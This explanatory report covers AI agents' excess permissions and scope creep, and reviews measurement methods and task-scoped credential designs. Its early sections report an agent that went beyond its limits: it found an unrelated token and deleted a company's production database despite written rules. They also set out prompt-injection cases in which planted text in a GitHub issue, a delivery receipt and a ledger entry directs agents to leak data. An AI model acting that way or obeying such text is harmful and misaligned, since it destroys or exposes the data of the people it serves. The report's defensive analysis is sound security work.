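According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential problem and decided, unprompted, to fix it by deleting a volume (a storage disk) at the hosting company Railway.

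The agent needed a Railway token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, which deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the production database.

Deleting the volume also deleted the backups, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

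More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On the Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. Leib reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) that the recovery took 30 minutes once Crane was in touch with Railway's chief executive. Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site, so PocketOS did not lose the three months of data that Crane's post describes as gone, though it did lose a weekend's work and some of its customers' trust. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a machine-written entry in an incident database, still lists significant data loss.

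When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it produced a long apology, saying in part that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of why it acted because, as Live Science points out, AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and agents can be sycophantic. Crane's better evidence is that the agent ran a destructive command despite being given written rules against it.

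### Whether a narrower token would have helped

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab lists the company's four layers of access from broadest to narrowest.

| Layer | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the user's account, across all workspaces |
| Workspace token | One workspace, with every project in it |
| Project token | One project, down to a single environment such as staging or production |
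| OAuth | Whatever a user agrees to when connecting an outside app |

Abdelwahab says the PocketOS token was account-scoped, the widest kind, although "the right scope existed". He concedes that Railway's token creation process didn't make it obvious which kind to pick, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

Crane, by contrast, wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful, and that customers couldn't limit one by operation, environment or resource. He was wrong about environment and resource, since Railway's *Public API Reference*, which predates the deletion, describes project tokens that work in only one environment of one project. He seems to have been right about operations, since neither that page nor its current version, *Public API*, mentions a way to limit a project token to certain operations.

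A project token would not have prevented the deletion if PocketOS kept staging and production in the same project, as Railway allows, and the token covered the whole project.

Railway's environment limit would have helped if the token had been for staging. PocketOS made this token to manage domains, and the domains that customers visit normally belong to production, so a project token for that job would probably have been a production token. Without a limit on which operations it allowed, it too could have deleted the production volume.

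The narrower token may not have worked for this job. According to a reply on Railway's support forum, project tokens support only deployment commands in the company's command-line tool, which PocketOS used to manage its domains. If that restriction already applied in April, PocketOS could choose only between an account token and a workspace token, and Railway advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access. Abdelwahab's claim that the right scope existed is therefore doubtful here, because PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains.

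A shorter-lived token might also have worked. If the token had expired once the domains were set up, the agent could not have used it after finding it in the file. This would not have helped if PocketOS changed its domains so often that it always needed a working token.

Stored keys can also leak without any mistake by an agent. In October 2026 an attacker broke into Railway itself and decrypted some customers' variables, the settings where companies often keep passwords and keys. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno et al., 2026) puts the number of affected workspaces at no more than about 100,000, or 1.85% of the total. Any keys that had already expired were useless to the attacker.

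Railway's remedy reduces the damage without narrowing anyone's access. Customers who deleted a volume in its dashboard already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted volumes immediately. After the incident, Railway gave the API the same delay. This protects well against deletion, but there is no equivalent for disclosure, because nobody can take back a secret once strangers have read it.

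### Agents that strangers can direct

The background section mentioned an agent that published its user's private repositories after reading text in a public one. The security company Invariant Labs staged this as a demonstration, using one public and several private repositories set up for the purpose, according to its *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025).

Anyone on GitHub can file an issue in a public repository, so the researchers filed one containing planted instructions. They then posed as the repository's owner and asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, collected information from the private repositories, and put it in a public pull request. The pull request disclosed the fictional owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

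The attack didn't depend on a bug in GitHub's software, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. The application asked the user to confirm each step by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users allow every step in advance.

With a narrower token, the agent would still have obeyed the planted text, but it would have had nothing private to publish. Newer models may resist such text better than Claude 4 Opus did, which would make the failure rarer but no less damaging when it happens.

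Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, suffered an attack. According to its *Post-mortem* (2026), the company set up an agent in December 2025 to sort incoming GitHub issues. Anyone could file an issue, and the agent could run commands on its host machine. Its GitHub permissions were narrow, letting it read the code and write to issues but not change the code.

Kanchi cites this case as an example of an agent with permissions broader than its task required, and describes the agent as sharing credentials with the release pipeline, the automated process that publishes new versions. According to Cline's more specific account, the agent and the pipeline shared a cache, a store of temporary files. Someone who controlled the agent could tamper with those files, take over the pipeline when it next ran, and obtain the keys for publishing Cline's software. An administrator who checked only the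 agent's GitHub permissions would have found nothing alarming.

A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan made it public on 9 February, and then removed the agent within 30 minutes. Cline also began replacing its publishing keys, but it deleted the wrong key for npm, the service that distributes its command-line tool. The exposed key stayed valid, although npm's management page showed no active keys.

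Eight days later, somebody used that key to publish a version of the tool that installed an extra program on users' machines. Cline replaced that version after about eight hours. The extra program was harmless, but the attacker could have chosen a harmful one. According to a report listed in the AI Incident Database, the tool has around 90,000 downloads a week, which would average about 4,300 every eight hours.

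Cline had removed the agent more than a week before the attack. If the key had expired by then, Cline's mistake of deleting the wrong key would not have mattered.

### Dangerous combinations

The agent in the GitHub demonstration could read private data, was exposed to untrusted text and had a way to send data out. This combination, which Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, makes a planner that reads widely risky. An attacker needs all three to steal data this way.

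Broad scope tends to let one agent read private data, read text written by outsiders and publish to the public, without anyone deciding to combine these abilities. Suppose a company keeps its salary files in one project, bug reports from customers in another, and its public website in a third. From its first day, an organisation-wide agent has everything an attacker needs, while an agent confined to one project has only part of it.

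Standing access has the same effect, but more slowly. One administrator might let an agent read salary files in March for a report on pay, and another might let it edit the website in June. Each decision looks reasonable by itself. If the March grant had ended with the report, the agent would not hold both permissions in June, though salary figures might still be in its notes.

The trifecta explains data theft but not every other kind of damage. The PocketOS agent did not need untrusted text to cause harm, and it sent no data out, so a company that checked its agents only for this combination could still lose a database.

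### Sequences of permitted actions

Harm can also come from a series of actions that the system would rightly allow individually. Chu (2026) reviews 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and treats this as one of the main ways attacks on agents differ from attacks on plain language models.

Suppose the purchasing department can add suppliers, and the finance department can pay invoices of up to €500 without approval. Neither department can both add a false supplier and pay it. An agent with both departments' permissions can add one false supplier and pay it 200 invoices of €500 each, for a total of €100,000, and all 201 requests pass their checks. Confining the agent to one department's permissions would preserve the division of duties.

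A widely scoped agent can take too many sequences of actions for anyone to review them all in advance and find the harmful ones. Parkinson and colleagues count two combinations of an operation and a resource needed to summarise one repository's issues, while the classic GitHub token in their example covers up to 2,000. Two combinations allow 2³, or 8, three-step sequences, while 2,000 allow 2,000³, or 8 billion. Almost all of these are harmless or pointless.

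Chu describes attacks in which planted text enters an agent's long-term memory and influences it weeks later, in an unrelated session. The damage depends on the permissions the agent has at that point, so a company that has narrowed them in the meantime has reduced what the attacker can do, even if it doesn't know about the planted text. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey, which covers work up to April 2026, tests attacks that build up across sessions, so there is little evidence on how often they succeed.

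### How often companies report overreach

Two surveys from 2026 suggest that most large companies have seen an AI agent exceed its scope. In one, the research and consulting firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 technology and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Of these leaders, 65% reported that an agent had acted out of scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). The sample covered North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Lagonsin, 2026, *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence*).

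The wording, which TechInformed gives as acting outside "its intended scope or authorized access", was broad and would include both a break-in and an unwanted email. About 29% reported a measurable impact on the organisation and about 36% a near miss. These add up to the headline figure, so more than half of the companies it counts appear to have caught the problem before it did material harm.

In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 8% of organisations said their agents never exceed their intended permissions, while 53% said they do so occasionally or sometimes. The Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) defines a violation as going beyond the task, authority or access an agent was meant to have. One of its examples is a purchasing agent that should only suggest suppliers but emails one to ask for a quote. The target systems may well have permitted such actions,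 so "exceeding permissions" here often means what Kanchi would call leaving the assignment.

The best available description of the sample comes from a minor news site, Claw Times, which reports 445 responses from IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. The site also subtracts the 8% from 100% and calls the result a 92% violation rate. That is correct only if the other 39% all said that their agents overstep often, and some of them may not have known.

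Companies that sell protection against this problem paid for both surveys. Cequence Security sponsored EMA's, and Zenity commissioned the other, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Claw Times reports that Zenity helped write the questions but the Alliance's own analysts handled the data. Sponsorship doesn't make the answers false, but it is a reason to be careful with broad wording and large headline numbers.

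Neither survey shows how often an individual agent oversteps. If a company runs 100 agents, and each independently has a 1% chance of overstepping in a year, the chance of at least one case is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A figure like EMA's is therefore compatible with agents that rarely overstep, but also with agents that overstep much more often without companies noticing.

The surveys don't show that broad scope caused the harm. To test that, researchers would have to compare incidents at companies with narrow grants and companies with broad ones, allowing for the number of agents and the work they do. The published figures only suggest that broad grants are common. In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. Cequence Security says the rest rely on broad standing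 permissions.

The answers about response times are more useful for judging damage. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 58% said detection and response take five hours or longer. In EMA's, only 32% said they could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes. A fast response can cut short an attack that lasts days, but nobody could have responded in time to stop a nine-second deletion. The limits have to be in place beforehand, and often they aren't. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 11% said their organisation automatically blocks agent actions that exceed their scope.

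### Whether the problem is new

Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, argues with good reason that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Long before agents arrived, people and ordinary software had far more access than they used, as the figures in the background section show. PocketOS had a key with unlimited permissions in a file and no recent backup that it could restore by itself. A careless employee or a faulty script could have deleted the same volume with that key. Cline admits that the individual techniques in its case were old, and a company can fail to cancel a key whether or not it uses AI.

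But much of this excess access did no harm because nobody used it. An ordinary script that lacks the right credential stops with an error message. When the PocketOS agent got stuck, it looked for another credential, read a file unrelated to its task, and worked out how to use what it found. As a result, a permission that had been harmless for months became dangerous.

The other real change is that text from strangers can direct an agent. Cline itself judged that an agent that reads text from strangers and can run commands lets every GitHub user run commands. Older software has sometimes had flaws that allowed this, but programmers could find and fix them. Invariant Labs found no such flaw in GitHub's server, because the agent was meant to read issues and act on text.

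Cosgrove is right about where the excess access comes from, and most of the remedies are old, but postponing them has become riskier. A company could once leave an unused key in a file for years with a fair chance that nothing would happen. Harm is more likely when an agent can read the file.

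## Scope creep: how authority outgrows the work and how to detect it

Scope creep occurs when an agent's authority grows beyond its present work or remains after its last justified use. It often starts with a grant that made sense at the time. PocketOS, for example, had a good reason to create the token that its coding agent later used to delete the production database.

### What counts as scope creep

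Let A be everything an agent can do on a given day, and N everything its work requires that day. The agent's excess authority is A \ N, everything in A but not in N. Scope creep is an increase in this excess over time. It can happen because A grows, or because N shrinks while A stays the same.

Suppose an agent starts with 10 permissions and needs them all. Over the next year it gets 5 more for a new duty, and an old duty that used 4 of the original permissions ends. The agent now has 15 permissions but needs only 11, although each one was justified when it was granted.

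An agent can have too much authority from the start, or it can accumulate too much over time, which is scope creep. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, a guide for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, warns separately against giving an agent a broad policy for convenience and against adding permissions each time the agent gets an access error and never revoking them. A careful administrator can avoid the broad policy when setting up the agent, but avoiding creep takes continuing work.

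Privilege escalation means getting past a limit. AWS's example is an agent that can edit its own access policies and uses this to give itself more authority. Scope creep sets off no alarm because it happens without anyone breaking a rule, when people with the right to grant access do so or leave old access in place.

An agent can also drift off its task while its permissions stay the same, as Kanchi's agents did when they cancelled each other's jobs. The EMA survey that Mascellino reports covered this kind of behaviour, so it doesn't show whether anybody's agents had gained authority.

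Researchers use similar names for different things. Chu uses "capability creep" for an attack in which an agent accumulates access through a series of permitted calls, which is closer to the false supplier example in the previous section. "Privilege creep", in a paper discussed below, covers only authority that remains after its last use.

### How authority grows

The most familiar cause of scope creep is a new duty. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because it's quick and the work seems to be read-only. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. The team grants broader access than it intended instead of redesigning the role. Microsoft calls this growth quiet, incremental and rarely revisited.

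Access errors can also expand an agent's authority, even when its duties haven't changed. If an agent mistakenly tries to open a database it doesn't need, it gets the same error as it would for one it does need. An engineer who grants a new permission after every such error will leave the agent with lasting access it has no use for. AWS therefore advises checking whether the request was legitimate before granting anything.

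Access can also remain after a project ends. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 31% of agent pilots in the EMA survey had been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned. Cequence Security says many of them had real access to company systems and credentials that nobody cleaned up, but it gives no number. A pilot is particularly likely to leave access behind because teams often give it an administrator's role to get it working. Microsoft counts failing to go back and replace that role among the fastest ways to create long-term risk.

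New resources can fall under an old grant, as the salary project did in the earlier example of an organisation-wide role. Old grants also expand when cloud providers introduce new operations. A role that allows every operation on a storage service usually allows those added next year as well. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* counted over 40,000 permissions across the main cloud platforms, and its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* counted 51,000.

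An agent that acts with a person's permissions gains authority whenever that person does, for example when they become head of a department. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey by the governance company Syskit in which 9% of organisations let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it.

Connections and consents can outlast their purpose. Someone who connects an agent to a document store for one report may never disconnect it. Coding agents can also save a user's approvals and apply them to later work. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of the actions that initially required approval no longer did after a series of ordinary tasks. After 64 tasks, the share was 12% for OpenAI's Codex and 84% for Google's Gemini CLI. For a third agent, Goose, it was 100%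 after a single task, because Goose saves approvals by tool name, so approving one use of a tool approves all later uses. Saved approvals remove a check on the agent's existing permissions in the target system, though they don't add new ones.

All of these routes widen an agent's authority, because an agent that lacks a permission it needs will fail and somebody will complain that day, while one with a permission it doesn't need still works. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, who says companies intend to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". They find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has become useful.

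### Measuring creep step by step

Distinguishing scope creep from a grant that was too wide at the start takes more than a count of an agent's permissions on one day. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes measures that can tell the two apart. It divides a piece of work into steps and compares what the agent could do at each step with what that step required.

Let A(t) be the set of permissions the agent can use at step t, and P(t) the set it needs at that step. In a workflow with T steps, the total exposure is

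exposure = |A(1) \ P(1)| + |A(2) \ P(2)| + … + |A(T) \ P(T)|

Each unnecessary permission adds 1 to the total exposure for every step in which the agent can use it. Yu and colleagues call the stale part of this exposure privilege creep. It counts only permissions that an earlier step justified and that no remaining step requires. They also count the permissions the agent can still use after the last step, which they call residual privilege debt.

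In the paper's simplest example, an agent reads a file, changes a configuration and sends a message. Each of the three steps needs one permission. Under task scope, the agent gets all three permissions at the start and keeps them. With on-demand grants, it gets each permission when it first needs it and then keeps it. With a step lease, each permission expires when its step ends. The table shows which permissions the agent can use at each step, with the number of unnecessary ones in brackets.

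| Step | Task scope | On-demand grants | Step lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | read, configure, message (2) | read (0) | read (0) |
| Change the configuration | read, configure, message (2) | read, configure (1) | configure (0) |
| Send the message | read, configure, message (2) | read, configure, message (2) | message (0) |
| **Total exposure** | **6** | **3** | **0** |
| **Stale part** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
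| **Left after the last step** | 3 | 3 | 0 |

On-demand grants halve the exposure by removing the part that comes from permissions granted before the agent needs them. The stale part stays at 3 under either arrangement, because neither revokes permissions the agent has finished using. The agent holds one such permission during the configuration step (read) and two during the message step (read and configure).

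Yu and colleagues then ran the same comparison on 12 workflows involving storage, communication and cloud operations. They added a full-access policy, which gives the agent every permission in the relevant area for the whole workflow. The averages were as follows.

| Policy | Total exposure | Never needed | Before first use | Stale | Left after the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 117.33 | 91.33 | 13 | 13 | 22.33 |
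| Task scope | 26 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| On-demand grants | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Step lease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three policies have the same stale exposure because each of them gives the agent every permission by the time it is needed and none of them withdraws it. In these workflows every step needs one permission, and no permission is needed twice. At step t, the agent therefore has t − 1 stale permissions, one from each earlier step, and a workflow with T steps has a stale exposure of

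0 + 1 + 2 + … + (T − 1) = T(T − 1)/2

The workflows have four to seven steps, for which the formula gives 6, 10, 15 and 21. These average 13, so equal numbers of workflows of each length would produce the published figure.

The same formula gives a stale exposure of 190 for a 20-step workflow and 780 for a 40-step workflow. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the exposure if each step needs something new. An agent that works for months on changing duties could therefore build up far more stale authority than in these short examples.

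Each part of the breakdown has a different remedy. Limiting an agent to the permissions its task requires removes the 91.33, by far the largest part. Granting each permission only when the agent needs it removes another 13. The last 13 remain until someone or something withdraws the access. A company could therefore approve requests carefully, one at a time, and still have as much creep as one that gave its agents everything on the first day.

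### What CreepScope leaves open

The researchers wrote the 12 workflows themselves, starting from the intended result and fixing the shortest series of actions that would reach it. The step lease scores zero because it relies on an oracle, a part of the test that is set up in advance with the permission each step needs. A real system has to work out what the agent needs and will sometimes get it wrong, so Yu and colleagues present zero as the best possible case.

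The full-access figure of 117.33 also depends on how many permissions the researchers included in each area. A longer list would have raised it without changing the agent's work, so it is not an estimate of how much worse full access is in a real company.

The results would also change if an agent needed the same permission more than once. Suppose an agent reads a file, changes the configuration and then reads the file again. Its permission to read isn't stale during the middle step, because the agent will need it again. With on-demand grants, the stale exposure falls from 3 to 1. Agents doing real work often go back to the same files, so stale exposure would probably grow more slowly than it does in the formula.

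The main weakness for choosing between project and organisation-wide scope is that the test program distinguishes permissions only by name. Yu and colleagues define a permission as including the resource it applies to, but their program counts permission to read as one permission whether it covers one bucket or 120. Comparing narrow and wide grants with these measures requires counting each resource separately.

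The researchers also ran a small experiment to test whether stale authority could matter in practice. A small language model, Qwen2 7B, had to read, draft, send and archive a message in a simulated email task. After it had sent the approved message, it received a delivery receipt containing a planted instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to do so in all 12 runs that contained the instruction. It succeeded in all nine runs where it still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. It also finished its proper task in every run. The experiment used one old, weak model on one task, and the runs differed only in their random seeds. It shows that an attack can succeed because of leftover authority, but Yu and colleagues don't claim to have measured how common creep is.

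### Comparing permissions granted with permissions used

Most cloud platforms log the requests they receive. An administrator can compare this log with the agent's permissions to find those the agent hasn't used. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer does this and can draft a narrower policy from the logged requests. AWS recommends such a review every quarter to find permissions that no longer match the work.

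The best-known result of this method is the finding, cited in the background section, that identities in one multi-cloud analysis used only 1% of their permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite this figure in October 2026, when it was already more than three years old. Their source, a post by Microsoft (2023) from 30 March, took it from Microsoft's cloud permissions report, which Simons (2023) had announced two days earlier.

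Microsoft based the report on more than 500 risk assessments across its own cloud, Amazon's and Google's. The report covers people and conventional software, such as apps, scripts and virtual machines, so the 1% is not direct evidence about AI agents. Microsoft was also selling a product for finding and removing unused permissions, and the customers it assessed may not be typical. Microsoft's next report gave a figure of 2% for 2023, based on customers with 209 million identities in total.

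The 1% probably reflects wide grants more than creep. According to Microsoft, over half of the identities were "super admins" with access to all permissions and resources. Someone who has 40,000 permissions and uses 400 of them is using 1% from the first day. Microsoft also found that more than 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. That is better evidence of creep, because most of these identities presumably did some work once.

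The percentage can change even when the grants and the work stay the same. If the cloud providers add operations until the same administrator has 51,000 permissions, 400 is only 0.8%. A company that wants to know whether an agent's authority is creeping should record the number of unused permissions and when each permission was last used, as well as the percentage. Microsoft's Permission Creep Index combines unused permissions with access to high-risk resources. A single reading measures excess authority at one point in time, so detecting creep requires a series of readings.

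### Owners, closed projects and reach

Whether an agent should keep a permission depends on whether the permission still has an owner and a purpose, as well as on whether the agent uses it. Microsoft recommends recording an owner and a purpose for every agent, and requiring fresh approval when the agent's work changes substantially. A reviewer can then check that the owner still has the same job at the company and still wants the agent to do what the record describes. Recording a specific purpose for each permission is also useful, because "helps the payments team" would justify almost anything, while "reads error reports to prepare the Monday summary" would not justify permission to delete them.

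A company can also compare its agents' grants with its list of closed projects. If a grant names a project that closed in June, the grant should probably have ended in June too. A program can run this quick check every night, but it works only for project-scoped grants, because an organisation-wide grant names no project. Even if an administrator made such a grant for one migration, nothing in the grant connects it to that migration. Broad scope therefore makes creep harder to find as well as more harmful, and only a written purpose can make up for the missing project name.

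Growth through new resources requires a different check, because the grant doesn't change. If the company with 20 projects of six buckets each creates one more such project every month, an agent with an organisation-wide role can reach 192 buckets after a year instead of 120, an increase of 60%. To detect the increase, the company has to calculate the agent's reach regularly and compare the results.

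That calculation should cover more than the grants in the agent's name. Yu and colleagues suggest basing it on active tokens, current access policies, credentials that others have delegated to the agent, and open sessions. Microsoft adds that a company should analyse the permissions in combination. Gaining one permission in a quarter may look like almost no change, but if that permission completes one of the dangerous combinations described in the previous section, it matters more than the 72 extra buckets.

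### One quarterly review

Suppose a company has an agent that coordinates software releases. On 1 October, a reviewer finds that the agent has 40 permissions and, according to the log, has not used 26 of them in the past 90 days. The reviewer also looks up each grant's owner and purpose and checks the list of closed projects, which includes a data migration that ended on 23 June.

| Permissions | Used in 90 days? | Owner and purpose | Decision |
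|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to read and update release schedules | Yes | The release manager confirms the need | Keep |
| 3 to restore schedules from a backup | No | The release manager wants them for emergencies | Keep |
| 12 to copy data for the migration | No | The project has closed | Remove |
| 2 to post to the migration's task list | Yes | The project has closed | Remove |
| 5 operations that the cloud provider added to an old role | No | Nobody asked for them | Remove |
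| 1 to change the payments system's settings | Yes | The recorded purpose is only to read them | Query |
| 6 in the marketing team's document store | No | The manager who connected it has left | Query |

The reviewer keeps 14 permissions, removes 19 and queries 7. A scheduled job was still using the two permissions for the migration's task list to post a nightly status report that nobody read. The reviewer replaces the old role with a narrower one to remove the five added operations.

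The queries need a deadline, because the agent can keep using those permissions until somebody answers. Suppose the release manager explains that the agent changed one payment setting in August, as a favour to another team, and won't need to do so again. The new head of marketing has never heard of the document connection. The reviewer removes all seven permissions, leaving the agent with 14 of its original 40.

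A review based on the log alone would also have left the agent with 14 permissions, but not the same ones. It would have removed the three for emergencies and kept the two for the closed project and the one for the payments system. The totals match by coincidence, so a manager who saw only the totals would not notice the error.

Timing is another weakness of relying on the log. At the previous review, on 1 July, a check of the log would have passed all 14 migration permissions, because the project had ended only eight days before and they still showed recent use. With a 90-day log and a review every 90 days, an unused permission remains for 90 to 180 days after its last use. Here the migration permissions had no justified use for 100 days, a stale exposure of 14 × 100 = 1,400 permission-days. If the reviewer had compared the grants with closed projects on 1 July, the exposure would have been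 14 × 8 = 112 permission-days.

### What the checks miss

An unused permission may still be necessary. If an agent helps close the company's accounts once a year, its permissions for that job will appear unused in about three out of four quarterly reviews. Emergency permissions may go unused for years, and removing them does no visible harm until somebody needs them urgently and has to find an administrator to restore them. Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat lack of use as a reason to propose removal to the permission's owner.

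Use doesn't show that a permission is justified either. Yang and colleagues found in tool-choice experiments that agents sometimes pick a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. A program that drafts an agent's new policy from its logged requests will include the permissions needed for improper requests too, so an attacker who has controlled the agent for a month can influence the policy. Parkinson and colleagues add that regular use shows the agent needs a permission from time to time, but not that it is safe for the agent to have it permanently. Their proposal therefore requires an owner's decision to adjust an agent's normal permissions. They warn that even this may not be enough, since additions that look reasonable one by one can add up to far too much.

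A log of calls also can't show authority that the agent never used. In the three-step example from CreepScope, the agent read a file, changed a configuration and sent a message, and each request was allowed. The log is identical under all three policies, although the exposure was 6, 3 or 0 depending on the policy. Even with a perfect log, the company therefore needs separate records of what the agent could have done.

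Those records can also omit credentials that the agent finds elsewhere. The token that the PocketOS agent found in a file would not have appeared in a list of the agent's own grants, so a review of those grants would have missed it. A search for old tokens would have been more useful.

Researchers have paid little attention to taking authority away from long-running agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding et al., 2026) reviews 435 works on what such agents carry over from earlier sessions, including memories, permissions and credentials. It finds that researchers focus more on how agents gather and retrieve this material than on how to control it or give it up.

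### How many companies can check

Most companies lack even a full record of their agents' actions. In Illumio's survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, according to Zorz. But 84% said yes when asked only whether they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems. This gap is a good reason to distrust general questions about confidence. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the survey covered 10 markets and that 70% of organisations now delegate decisions to AI that needed human approval a year ago.

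Illumio sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results. The 49% is also what respondents believe about their own systems, and the true share may well be lower, since few of them will have tested whether their records are complete. Even with a full record of actions, a company needs more information to detect scope creep.

Syskit surveyed 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at British and American organisations with at least 500 employees. While 91% were confident they could see which agents were active and what those agents could reach, only 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access. Without one, a reviewer has nothing to compare an agent's reach with. Only 43% had thoroughly reviewed permissions before introducing AI tools, so most of the others would have no reliable baseline for measuring how much access has grown.

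Poireault also reports that 4% of survey respondents could produce a complete report for an outside auditor on who has access to what within an hour, while 55% would need a day or longer. Syskit sells software for this purpose, and an hour is a demanding standard. A company that takes a day can still manage a quarterly review, but it will struggle to track access from week to week, and an agent can gain access to a new project as soon as somebody creates it.

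## Granting permissions for one task at a time

A company can prevent much of this build-up through task-level scoping, which means giving an agent fresh permissions for each task and removing them when the task ends. This is difficult because a person or a program has to work out what each task needs before the agent starts.

### From the task description to a credential

Suppose a customer-support agent gets the task "find out why invoice 881 was charged twice and draft a reply". A system with task-level scoping goes through five steps.

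1. It reads the task description.
2. It predicts that the agent needs to read tickets, read billing records, write draft replies and issue refunds.
3. It compares this prediction with the role's limit, which is the most any support agent may have. The limit doesn't include refunds, so the system drops that permission.
4. It issues a credential for the other three permissions.
5. It withdraws the credential when the task ends.

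The agent gets only the permissions that the system predicts it will need for the task and that its role allows. For example, the role may allow support agents to read the customer directory, but this agent can't, because the system didn't predict a need for it.

The prediction can include permissions the task doesn't need or omit ones it does. The role's limit removes some of the unneeded permissions but doesn't add any missing ones. Some designs remove access before the task ends. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes one that revokes a temporary permission once the agent finishes the part of the task that justified it.

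### Cloudflare's model: one agent, one run

*The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock), a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, defines an agent as a single run of a single task. If a company reconciles its accounts every night, tonight's run and tomorrow's count as two agents, even though the same software does both. Each run gets its own credential, which expires by the time the run ends.

In Cloudflare's model, a person or an authorised system writes a permissions template in advance for each kind of task, such as "reconciliation may read these three tables and post to this channel". Permissions are not predicted from the task's wording. When a person or system starts a run, the system enforcing permissions keeps only those in the template that both the initiator and the agent's service already have. It then applies any further restrictions from the data's owners. The remaining permissions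 are the maximum for that run. The agent can ask for fewer, but it needs a newly authorised task to get more.

The ceiling on permissions can also drop during a run. In Silverlock's example, a finance agent has ten minutes to collect a report from a payment processor, compare it with two ledgers and post a summary. It may also contact the processor's support desk. The report contains protected data, so the system closes the agent's connections to the processor and the support desk before releasing the report to it. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to obey, but it can no longer contact the support desk. It can't put the account history in the summary either, because the summary can contain only a status and totals.

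Silverlock describes a design but reports no measurements. Cloudflare also sells the kind of network and computing services the design relies on. The design requires one clear source of authority for each run, so it doesn't settle whose permissions apply when several people share an agent, which Silverlock calls an open problem.

### How much exposure task scoping removed

Noyan tested the prediction step in September 2026, using 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task came with a list of the permissions it needed, chosen from 15. The permissions fall into three risk tiers. The four riskiest carry a weight of 3, the next eight a weight of 2, and the last three a weight of 1, so an agent with all 15 has an exposure of

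4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31

The measure is the share of those 31 points that a system withholds from the agent, averaged over the tasks. Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, to predict permissions on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The departments' role limits alone withheld 27.9% on average, and adding the model raised this to 84.4%.

The gap depends partly on how broad the roles were. Engineering and Security each kept 26 of the 31 points, so a company with tighter roles would gain less. The comparison with an agent with every permission also makes the gain look larger, since most companies already use roles. The classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure that the role limits left, which is probably the more useful figure.

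The measure counts a withheld permission as removed exposure even if the agent needed it, so a system that grants nothing scores 100%. Suppose a task needs one permission from each tier, with a total weight of 6. A system that grants exactly those three removes 25 of 31 points, or 80.6%. If it withholds the riskiest of the three, its score rises to 90.3%, even though the agent can't do the task.

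This happened on a small scale in the test. The classifier alone removed 84.2% of the exposure, and the role limits raised that to 84.4% by blocking permissions that two tasks needed. Noyan's other figures imply that a system granting exactly what each task needed would have removed about 86% at most. The 84.4% is therefore close to the best a usable system could achieve, but it doesn't show how many tasks the agent could still finish.

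### What the predictions cost

Noyan counted the tasks in which the classifier denied at least one permission the agent needed. The classifier assigns each permission a confidence between 0 and 1 and grants it if the confidence is high enough. At the main setting, the thresholds are 0.7 for the riskiest tier, 0.5 for the middle one and 0.3 for the lowest. Noyan also gave the same job to Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, along with six worked examples.

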